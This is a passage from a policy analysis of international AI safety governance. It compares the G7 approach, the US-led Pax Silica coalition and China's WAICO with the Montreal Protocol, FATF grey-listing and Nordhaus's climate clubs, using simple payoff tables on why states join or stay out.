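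Kraus notes that the Biden administration sought exemptions for private companies. The other negotiators accepted a weaker treaty, partly to attract more countries, but GPPi thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify it. The members made concessions to secure American participation and may not get it. In a future negotiation, they could make such concessions take effect only when the United States ratifies, and keep stronger rules among themselves until then.

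### Brussels, Washington and London

European law is the strictest. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and allows fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a detailed code of practice on how to comply, but Meta refused.

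The United States has no equivalent federal law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary safety testing for the biggest laboratories, according to Axios. American developers have no general duty to pass a test, but the government may restrict a model without warning, as it did with Anthropic's. The US government has also been hostile to foreign rules. According to Kraus, when it renamed its AI safety institute in 2025, it also told the new centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That centre would presumably have to agree on tests with the Europeans.

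Britain tests models through its AI Security Institute but has no general AI law. It sometimes sides with Washington for opposite reasons. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, both countries refused to sign a declaration that 61 countries and regional blocs accepted. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* explains that the Americans disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, while the British thought it was too vague on global governance and national security.

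Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed Britain's latest idea, a "Manchester Compact", on November 30, 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and will use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek support. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he thinks international principles should come before a British AI bill.

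The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so the compact would not be a coalition of democracies. China could help write the principles from the start, which should make them easier for it to accept. But the G20 works by consensus, so either China or the United States could remove anything it disliked. Britain will also be asking others for independent checks that its own law does not yet require. Passing a short domestic bill first would make the request more convincing.

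After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation on risk assessment but said that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews. Her position suggests a minimal common standard that would still be useful, in which members would run the same tests and accept one another's results, but each would decide in its own law what to do about a model that failed. Developers would save time, and governments that disagreed would at least be working from the same evidence.

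### Beginning without the United States

Other democracies can start without US approval. The Paris Call could become the core of such a group, and smaller partnerships have already formed. France and Germany agreed in July to cooperate more closely on AI safety and development (MLex, *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced*, 2026). Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security in October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Together these countries have the skills to develop tests, and the EU has a law that could make those tests mandatory.

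They would have little to offer as a reward, since the United States and China control 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford figures cited by Fortune (2026). Outsiders would not change their laws for access to European or Canadian models while America offered better ones and China offered free ones. The Associated Press reports that Cohere's chief executive told the leaders at Evian that the G7 should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the first. That would reduce dependence on Washington, but it would take years and a great deal of computing power.

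The group's main strength would be its markets. American companies accept European rules because they want European customers, and a shared standard covering the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan would be harder for them to ignore. It could improve the safety of American models even if Congress never acted, because a developer that tests a model for Europe has little reason to withhold the results elsewhere. The group would have less influence over Chinese developers, because they earn much of their money at home and anyone can download many of their models.

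Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese equipment and South Korean memory would give the group more leverage over China. To bargain over safety with their existing export restrictions, these countries would have to be free to lift them if China complied. Washington would try to prevent that, and it has the means to, because ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in California.

Washington could also punish the group for regulating American companies. Kraus notes that in February 2025 Trump ordered officials to prepare tariffs and other measures against foreign rules that discriminate against American companies. Washington could again cut off access to models. In the joining condition, fear of retaliation lowers p, the chance that members will impose a penalty, especially when the penalty falls on an American company. A group without the United States could therefore start with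 shared tests and incident reports, which give Washington little to retaliate against, and add conditions for selling models later. The group would have a text ready if a future American government wanted to join.

### No penalty for staying out

So far, democracies broadly agree that developers of frontier models should test for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, let outsiders check the results, and report serious incidents. They have not agreed on which models this covers, which tests to run, what counts as failure or who may stop a release. The EU has answered some of these questions, but its rules bind only companies that sell there.

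A country loses nothing by staying outside the Hiroshima code or the Paris Call. The EU's fines apply to developers whether or not their governments have signed anything, and the American scheme for trusted partners has no published link to a safety standard. The chip controls on China do not depend on the democracies' standards either, which are mostly unwritten.

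## Pax Silica and China's rival AI organisation

The G7 has safety principles but offers almost no reward for following them. Pax Silica, a coalition led by the US State Department, has much more to offer but doesn't require safety rules in return. Its members include the United States, which designs the leading AI chips, and countries that supply much of the machinery, memory and minerals for making them. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and at least one country has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica.

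### From seven founders to 26 signatories

Jacob Helberg launched Pax Silica for the State Department in Washington on December 12, 2025. The coalition tries to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as reducing global dependence on China.

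Reports disagree about Pax Silica's original signatories. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) correctly counts seven. The Atlantic Council counts 11, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* names the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the first to sign. Both countries attended the first summit, but the Emirates joined in January and the Netherlands in June.

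| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| By May 6, 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
| By late October 2026 | Paraguay and one other | 26 |

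The May figure comes from the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) names the ten that joined in June. The State Department then welcomed Paraguay as the 26th signatory, according to ABC Color's *Gobierno firma con EE.UU. ceder energía y tierras raras para centros IA* (2026).

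That leaves one signatory unexplained. ITIF had counted 25 by August, so a country may have joined over the summer with little publicity. Or somebody may have counted Greece twice, since GovCon Exec listed it as a member in the spring, before it signed.

The total of 26 counts the EU as one signatory and leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but endorsed the principles in a separate statement. It also leaves out observers such as Estonia, which signed only a statement on AI policy at the June summit, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Thirty-five countries signed that statement, and they are easy to mistake for members.

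### What the members promise

Tanner and colleagues call the founding declaration nonbinding, and its wording is weak. Members "encourage efforts" to cooperate and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration mentions frontier models once, in a list of parts of the supply chain. It does not require members to test models, report incidents or limit training runs.

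The wording has also become milder towards China. The founders wrote of "coercive dependencies" and wanted data networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The text in the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* refers instead to "excessive dependencies" and doesn't mention countries of concern. The passages ABC Color quotes in its report on Paraguay follow this version.

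Ten members went a little further on November 15, 2026, by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines what the signatories want to protect, including "critical infrastructure", such as ports, power supplies and communications networks, and "sensitive technologies", which hostile actors could use to gain a military advantage or economic leverage.

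The signatories come closest to addressing AI safety in the second definition, where a clause covers technology whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could threaten their security. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon might qualify. But they don't say how to identify such a model or what its developer must do about it. The definition probably wouldn't cover a company losing control of its own system without any theft or misuse. The declaration refers throughout to "super intelligence", but according to a footnote, some participants take this to mean just AI.

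The signatories also agreed to set up working groups and proposed five:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security
- security and resilience

The group on security and resilience would be the natural place to develop a safety standard. The group would have to take account of the June statement on AI policy, whose signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" (*Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The statement also mentions "secure and trusted" AI, so a government could sign it and still require safety tests. But a company that wanted to avoid the tests could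 cite the same statement to oppose them.

### Benefits with little connection to membership

Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee the promised access to American technology. British companies lost access to Anthropic's best models in June even though Britain was a founder. American companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to some countries, including Singapore, another founder. Tanner and colleagues, reporting on a July discussion among AI policy experts, write that many signatories wanted reassurance about their access to American models. Several participants in the discussion wondered what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public plan.

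Some members can expect investment. The Philippines is to get a 16.2-square-kilometre industrial zone, the coalition's first infrastructure project, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Paraguay hopes to use its hydropower and minerals to gain data centres and jobs. President Santiago Peña said his country was becoming a producer of technology instead of a consumer.

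American public money has been slower to appear. In March the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or officials had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Shippers would attach cryptographic records to their goods, AI would help customs officers assess risks, and approved cargo would clear customs faster. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmation that anyone had won the contract.

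The Panama project could matter for safety. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the analyst Jeffrey Bean suggests that its tracking data could help enforce export controls on AI chips. Belfield's chip agreement and MIRI's draft both require governments to know where those chips are. A customs system that governments adopt to speed up trade could supply part of that information, and they might accept it more readily than a system designed for arms control.

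### Choosing members for what they own

In a January speech at the Hudson Institute, Helberg called the members "capable partners" and said he was talking to others with "unique capabilities". An analyst at the National University of Singapore also told Fortune (2025) that the founders were chosen for their capabilities. Japan and South Korea make advanced chips, Australia has minerals, and Israel has expertise in AI and defence.

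Qatar and the United Arab Emirates fit this pattern. They are monarchies in which voters cannot replace the ruler, but they have energy and very large investment funds. According to Bean, plans for the Pax Silica Fund include money from Mubadala, an Emirati state investor. Canada, a democracy and G7 member, sent guests to the first summit but has not joined. Democracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for membership.

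This makes Pax Silica a poor starting point for the coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026, whose members would have to reject AI-powered repression. If Washington imposed that rule now, it would have to exempt or expel governments whose money and energy it wants. O'Keefe's approach, which judges states by how they regulate AI, would suit the existing members better. When the UAE joined, Al Otaiba welcomed "strong safeguards" and "shared standards" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The Emirati company G42 proposed a framework for meeting Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

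The Gulf states seem willing to accept conditions in return for American technology. The main obstacle to a safety condition is that the US government hasn't asked for one.

### The organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, warning that AI could become a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them. Most of the others are in Asia and Africa, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan.

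China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the United Nations Charter. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* says any sovereign state may join. Members are to cooperate on AI and its governance so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the ministry. The word "safe" goes further than anything in the Pax Silica founders' declaration about frontier models, but the ministry gives no test or threshold for it. Nor does it explain how members will vote, who will pay or what would happen to a state that broke the rules.

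China presents the organisation mainly as help for poorer countries. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) calls it a response to the Global South's wish to close the digital divide. Outlook Business mentions training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. The day after the signing, Chinese government departments published a separate plan for international cooperation on data, computing power, open-source development and applications, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

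Speakers at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought WAICO offered more appearance than clear commitment. They said it had no Western members and few African ones. The criticism about African membership is a little unfair, since ten of the 29 founders are African, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Their more serious criticism was that China has helped other countries build AI capacity mainly by releasing open models, and less through diplomatic promises. Anyone can download those models, so a government gains little extra by joining WAICO.

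That could change if the best Chinese models stopped being free, because WAICO could then become a way to obtain them. The same speakers saw Chinese companies becoming less open under commercial pressure, and Beijing's draft export controls would let the government decide who gets unpublished technology.

### Beijing's objection to exclusive groups

Asked about the San Francisco signing the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA. Xi Jinping had similarly called in July for a "symphony of global collaboration" instead of a "solo performance" by one country. The State Department has said since the launch that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY.

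The complaint about ideology doesn't fit Pax Silica, which has admitted absolute monarchies and a close partner of both China and Russia. It would fit Amodei's June coalition much better. The complaint about closed groups is stronger, since CEPA, a Washington think tank, finds the membership criteria unclear. Publishing a safety standard as the condition of entry would answer much of this complaint, because Beijing could then choose to meet the standard.

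### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration around the time of the June summit. On July 16 its deputy prime minister and minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan has valuable minerals and borders both China and Russia, so it has good reason to want American investment without offending its neighbours.

Neither side seems to have made Kazakhstan choose between them. The milder Pax Silica text also removes the most likely source of conflict, since a member that bought Chinese network equipment would have had trouble with the original promise about countries of concern. Kazakhstan's decision to join both therefore shows that each membership requires little, and it is weak evidence about what states would do if membership required something difficult.

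Other countries also deal with both sides without formally joining both blocs. Indonesia helped found WAICO, but American plans include Indonesia in a second phase of the cargo system, according to Bean. The Emirates belong to Pax Silica but also work with China on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Many companies also deal with both sides, and Tanner and colleagues describe firms that combine American and Chinese models according to price and availability.

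### What a second supplier does to the penalty

A coalition with a real safety standard would face a harder choice about countries like these, because it would have to decide whether members could also belong to a rival bloc. For the invented state from the joining condition, membership is worth 60, compliance reduces that by 50, and staying out is worth 40. The state expects an 80% chance of a penalty of 50 if it stays out. Suppose a rival bloc now offers it benefits worth 15 with no conditions.

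| Situation | Joining the coalition yields | Staying out yields | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival bloc | 60 − 50 = 10 | 40 − 40 = 0 | Joins |
| Rival bloc, and the state may belong to both | 10 + 15 = 25 | 0 + 15 = 15 | Joins |
| Rival bloc, but the coalition forbids double membership | 10 | 15 | Stays out |
| The state may belong to both, but the rival's chips cut the penalty to 30 | 25 | 40 − 24 + 15 = 31 | Stays out |

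The benefits offered by China's rival organisation discourage a state from joining the coalition only if the coalition demands exclusivity, because otherwise the state can have them either way. The rival's chips are a bigger problem because they reduce the penalty for staying out, whatever the coalition's membership rules.

In the last row, the coalition could win the state back by raising the value of membership by just over 6. If it also forbade double membership, it would have to raise the value by more than 21. A coalition that mainly wants safer AI should therefore let its members trade with China and join WAICO, as long as they keep the safety rules. A coalition that also wants to hold back Chinese industry will find exclusivity harder to give up.

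China can only partly play the rival's role today. It gives its open models to everyone, but Huawei still has few chips to spare for other countries.

### Division or better offers

Several participants in the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together lead countries to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. They also thought the United States and China might adopt different technical standards for AI agents. Agents built to different standards would be harder to test in the same way, so a safety agreement would need two sets of tests.

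The Australian Institute of International Affairs thinks a successful Pax Silica could insulate its members completely from Chinese interference. With fully separate supply chains, each side would lose less by breaking with the other. This would make American trade threats more believable, but it would also weaken the deterrent effect that McFaul thinks China's trade has on a war over Taiwan.

The main argument for competition is that it gives smaller countries bargaining power. A government that both the United States and China want as a partner can ask for investment, training and reliable access, and it is less exposed if one of them cuts it off. The Carnegie Endowment calls Pax Silica a reversal of the abandoned diffusion rule and argues that American technology will have to compete with homegrown alternatives as well as Chinese ones, particularly in India. Bean warns that partners may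 turn to less secure systems if they see no clear benefit from the American offer.

So far the division is milder than the critics feared. Countries deal with both sides, and Trump and Xi met four days after the San Francisco signing. However, the two blocs have asked too little of their members to show what would happen under pressure. Direct talks between the US and China have not proved much either. Just before Trump and Xi met, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the emergency channel for AI incidents was still not working.

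Better offers to governments will not necessarily make AI safer. The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Blocs competing to win over governments will therefore tend to offer chips, money and training. A safety rule makes an offer less attractive, so each bloc has a reason to leave it out if the other does.

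The two blocs could avoid this by requiring the same few tests, such as one for whether a model helps users make biological weapons. A country could then bargain over everything else but could not escape the tests by changing supplier. A Chinese government research academy created a small opening for this at another United Nations meeting in July, when it invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. The Global Dialogue, which includes every member of both blocs, meets again in New York in May 2027. The experts at the July discussion doubted that the United Nations would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, and a shared test would be specific enough to try.

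## The Montreal Protocol, the money-laundering blacklist and climate clubs

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO penalizes countries for staying out. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join, and every country eventually joined. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries that fall short of its standards, and banks treat those countries as riskier to deal with. A climate club would put tariffs on imports from countries that do too little to cut their emissions. No government has set up a club with such tariffs, but the economist William Nordhaus modelled one to estimate how large they would have to be.

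### How the ozone treaty closed its market

In the 1980s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans, and as solvents. CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol at first required members to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1999, and later changes banned both. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a member could not meet its limit by closing a factory and buying from abroad.

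Article 4 of the treaty covers trade with countries that stay out. Under the original version, published by the United Nations Environment Programme as UNEP's *Article 4*, members agreed to:

- ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect
- draw up a list of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too
- consider, within five years, restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents
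- discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members, and stop subsidising or insuring exports that would help them produce CFCs

Developing-country members also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993. Richer members could continue, but according to the treaty text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. Every ton they sold to a non-member therefore reduced what their own industries could use. Members later replaced this arrangement with an export ban that applied to all of them.

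The amended text, also published by UNEP, treats a country that rejects the limits on a particular chemical as a non-member for trade in that chemical, so a government could not join early to keep its market access and then ignore later, stricter rules. A similar clause would be useful for AI because any standard written today will need tightening.

A country that had never signed could also escape the trade bans if it had reported its data and a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the limits. The bans therefore depended on conduct, and a government that disliked the treaty for political reasons could still avoid them.

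### Who joined, and when

The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989. The United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union had all ratified it by then, so the largest CFC producers were members from the start. China and India stayed out. They used few CFCs but expected to make many more refrigerators, and they did not want to pay extra for substitutes.

Members made the terms easier for poorer countries. A developing country that used little of the controlled chemicals could delay each cut by ten years, although it eventually had to reach the same limits as everyone else. In 1990 the members also agreed to create a fund, which Gallagher describes, in a legal analysis of that year's amendments, as a way to encourage wide participation. Rich members pay into it in proportion to their United Nations dues, and it covers poorer members' compliance costs. Contributions had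 reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 membership was universal.

It is hard to tell from these dates how much the threat mattered. China and India joined soon after the offer of money, but also shortly before the export ban began in 1993. They had demanded the money, which suggests the threat alone would not have been enough. But the threat gave them a reason to accept a modest fund instead of holding out for a larger one.

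### Why the threat was believable

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were the main incentive to join. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a treaty of this kind must attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Meeting one of these requirements tends to make another harder to meet. Tougher penalties, for example, lead governments to demand weaker limits.

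The Protocol avoided this partly because members would have gained by carrying out their threat. If outsiders had gone on making CFCs freely, production would have moved to them, which economists call leakage, and members would have lost business without saving the ozone layer. A ban on outsiders' goods would have reduced leakage, so outsiders had good reason to expect one. According to Barrett, the members never had to impose the restrictions.

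The threat also grew with the membership. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined. In most environmental treaties, each new member makes free riding more attractive, but under the Montreal Protocol each one also left outsiders with one fewer customer. Once enough countries had joined, the loss of trade outweighed the benefit of free riding, and the treaty became self-enforcing, meaning that no country gained by leaving or staying out.

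Barrett himself gives reasons not to expect this to happen often. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals cost little compared with that harm. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, for which the treaty opened a market. DuPont, the largest producer, had supported international limits since 1986.

Cheap substitutes and industry support probably explain why the rich countries started the Montreal Protocol. They explain its universal membership less well, because a country that stayed out could have kept making the old chemicals and selling them cheaply. The trade limits removed that option. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows what can happen without a trade penalty. Canada joined it but in 2005 was emitting 30% more than its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the excess,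 plus another 30% of it, in the next period, but it could first negotiate a generous limit for that period.

### Counting chips is easier than counting what they make

Inspectors could measure CFCs by weight, and a small number of chemical plants made them. Advanced AI chips are similar in that a few companies make them and governments could count them. The Protocol requires licences for imports and exports, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, and this system would be a reasonable model for tracking chips. But the danger of a trained model can't be measured by weight, and copying a model doesn't require a factory.

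Jurisdictional certification, under which members would refuse products that contain AI from uncertified countries, could face the same problem as the clause about goods made with CFCs. Barrett reports that experts judged a ban on those goods impracticable, and members never adopted it. Customs officers could not tell whether somebody had cleaned a circuit board with a CFC solvent. They would be no better at telling whether an uncertified model had written part of a program or designed a drug. A rule against selling access to the model itself would be much easier to enforce.

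Substitutes can help or hurt a treaty, depending on what they replace. Alternatives to CFCs made it easier to comply with the Montreal Protocol, whereas Huawei's chips make it easier to refuse the coalition's terms, because they are an alternative to what it would withhold. A government that wants the most capable AI model possible has no safe substitute comparable to the new refrigerants, at least until somebody can build a model that is both safe and equally capable.

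The leading AI companies do resemble DuPont in that they are well placed to meet a safety standard and would benefit if it shut out cheaper competitors. That could win their support, but it is also why critics suspect them of wanting a cartel.

The biggest difference is that the ozone treaty's founders included all the main producers. China was a potential producer that wanted to sell to them. China already ranks second in AI and has a large market of its own, so a coalition without it could not shrink the outside market nearly as much.

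Barrett advised splitting climate cooperation into separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each with a penalty that suits it. He was still calling for narrow, binding agreements on the Montreal model in January 2024, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett*. Applied to AI, this would mean separating a rule against models that help people make biological weapons from any limit on general progress. The weapons rule is closer to a ban on CFCs, because developers can obey it without giving up much that customers want. Slowing all progress is more like cutting carbon dioxide, because it affects the whole economy.

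### A list without sanctions

The G7 founded the FATF with the European Commission and eight other countries, and it now has 40 members. Its standards require governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, and to make banks check who their customers are. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that promise to follow the same standards, although these countries had little say in writing them.

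Officials from other countries visit each jurisdiction to carry out a "mutual evaluation". They rate its laws from compliant to non-compliant, and separately judge how well the laws work. A jurisdiction with too many poor ratings has some time to improve before the FATF considers listing it.

The grey list contains countries that have agreed to a plan for fixing their problems, and the FATF monitors their progress. The list carries no formal sanctions. The black list is for countries that have not cooperated. In October 2023 it contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. The FATF asked for countermeasures against North Korea and Iran but only for extra checks on business with Myanmar. The grey list had 23 countries at the time.

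Grey-listing hurts a country mainly through banks. Regulators in the United States and elsewhere fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, and these fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained that banks have no agreed way to measure a country's risk of money laundering, so they find it convenient to use a public list in their risk models. Customers in a listed country may then face slower payments and higher fees, or lose their bank. Local banks press the government to change the law so that the country can leave the list.

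This arrangement avoids the problem that weakens most threats of sanctions, because governments do not have to agree on a penalty or give up much to impose it, and a foreign leader cannot easily bargain with hundreds of banks for an exemption.

### Laws that changed quickly

Morse tested the list's effect by comparing how soon listed and unlisted countries passed strong laws against financing terrorism. The current listing process began in February 2010. About 20 countries had such laws in 2009, and more than 100 did in 2015.

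| | Listed countries | Countries not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Had a strong law in 2009 | None | About 20% |
| Chance of adopting one within five years | Nearly 100% | About 25% |

Listed countries were eight times as likely as unlisted ones to adopt a strong law. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, took longer to adopt one than some much poorer countries.

The comparison cannot show how much of this was due to the banks. The FATF lists countries with weak laws, gives them a plan for improving and keeps checking on them, which could speed up legislation without market pressure. Morse's best evidence for the banks' role is that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking changed their laws fastest. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) also finds that international banks moved resources away from listed states.

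Evidence about the size of the financial damage is mixed. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate that grey-listing reduces inflows of money by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly national product. They compared listed countries with estimates of how those countries would have fared without the listing, and also looked for a sudden change when the FATF published its decision. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) finds that grey-listing was associated mainly with economic harm between 2008 and 2015, but with some benefits later. The fall in cross-border bank lending that Morse found is not statistically significant in a larger sample of countries.

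The blacklist could change laws even if listed countries lose little on average. A finance minister who sees other listed countries struggling and hears warnings from local banks may change the law rather than risk being listed. This is consistent with Drezner's argument that studies of imposed sanctions miss much of the effect of threats.

However, the damage that does occur fades slowly. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the grey list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. A penalty encourages a state to join only if joining ends the penalty, so the lasting part of the damage gives a listed government no reason to reform. It only helps to deter countries that are not yet on the list.

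### What the laws achieved

Passing a law was much easier than making banks follow it. Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the requirement to criminalize money laundering. But in experiments that tested how well banks screened their customers, only 30% of banks in the United States and 52% in the United Kingdom complied, although both countries helped found the FATF and expected everyone else to follow the same rule.

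Much of the harm from listing falls on poorer countries. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* finds that only three places on the 2025 list, Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands, belonged to the Global North, while 12 were African countries. Listing can make it more expensive for migrants to send money home. Morse adds that Caribbean countries where four or five international banks once operated may now have only one, and that for a time no bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. The list contributed to this, as did stricter banking rules and the cost of checking customers. The FATF has since urged banks to judge customers individually, but it cannot order them to.

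An AI coalition that listed countries according to their legislation should expect the same result. Parliaments would pass laws requiring safety tests, but some regulators would never look at the tests. To avoid this, evaluators would have to examine how a country's developers had tested their models. The coalition would also have to be willing to list the United States or Britain if they did badly, which the FATF has never done.

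### Could cloud companies do the work of banks?

Many AI developers depend on private companies for chips, cloud computing, investment and insurance. If regulators fined cloud companies for serving dangerous projects, those companies would want to know which countries supervised their developers properly, and a public list would help. Cloud companies could also report suspicious activity, as banks do. They would be among the first to see unusual increases in computing power, which Wagman, a former chair of the FATF's risk group, includes among the warning signs that governments should agree on for AI.

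This can work on many countries because a handful of American companies provide much of the world's cloud computing. But the threat of losing access is weaker in AI than in finance, because a country cut off from American models can download Chinese ones, while one cut off from the big international banks has few other ways to pay for imports. Cloud companies might also drop harmless customers in poor countries to save the cost of checking them.

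The list would have much less effect on China. Most countries that the FATF has listed are small or middle-sized, and banks can often drop customers there without losing much business, but China is far too important for that. China has also been a FATF member since 2007, so it helps apply the standards it must meet. The FATF's record, which Brookings cites as a model for AI, therefore offers little guidance on forcing a large rival to adopt a standard. The list might help a coalition that already included China to discipline smaller countries.

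### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) explains that countries acting alone do too little about climate change because each suffers only part of the damage from its own emissions. If a ton of carbon dioxide causes $25 of damage worldwide, a country with 10% of the world economy suffers about $2.50 of it, so that is the most it has reason to spend to prevent a ton of emissions. Nordhaus calculates that if every country reasons this way, the average carbon price will be only about 12% of the best price for the world.

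Voluntary agreements improve on this only slightly. As a group grows, the carbon price that is best for the whole group rises above what any one member would choose alone, so members have more reason to leave. Nordhaus finds that if all countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable.

His club would instead agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on everything that members import from outsiders. He models the world as 15 regions, each acting to maximise its own income, with avoided climate damage counted as income. A group counts as stable if no set of regions could do better by joining or leaving together.

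In one example, the carbon price is $25, all the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | If it joins | If it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by letting others pay. The 4% tariff raises the benefit of joining by about $52 billion. Of this, $36.7 billion is what the United States would gain inside, mainly by taxing the remaining outsiders, and $15.6 billion is the trade losses it would avoid by not staying outside. The gain inside shrinks as more countries join, because fewer outsiders remain to tax.

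Nordhaus tested four carbon prices, each with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if everyone joins | Results with a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | A 3% tariff achieves all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | A 3% tariff achieves all the possible gains; at 1%, six regions stay out |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the gains; at 2%, membership keeps changing and averages about three regions |
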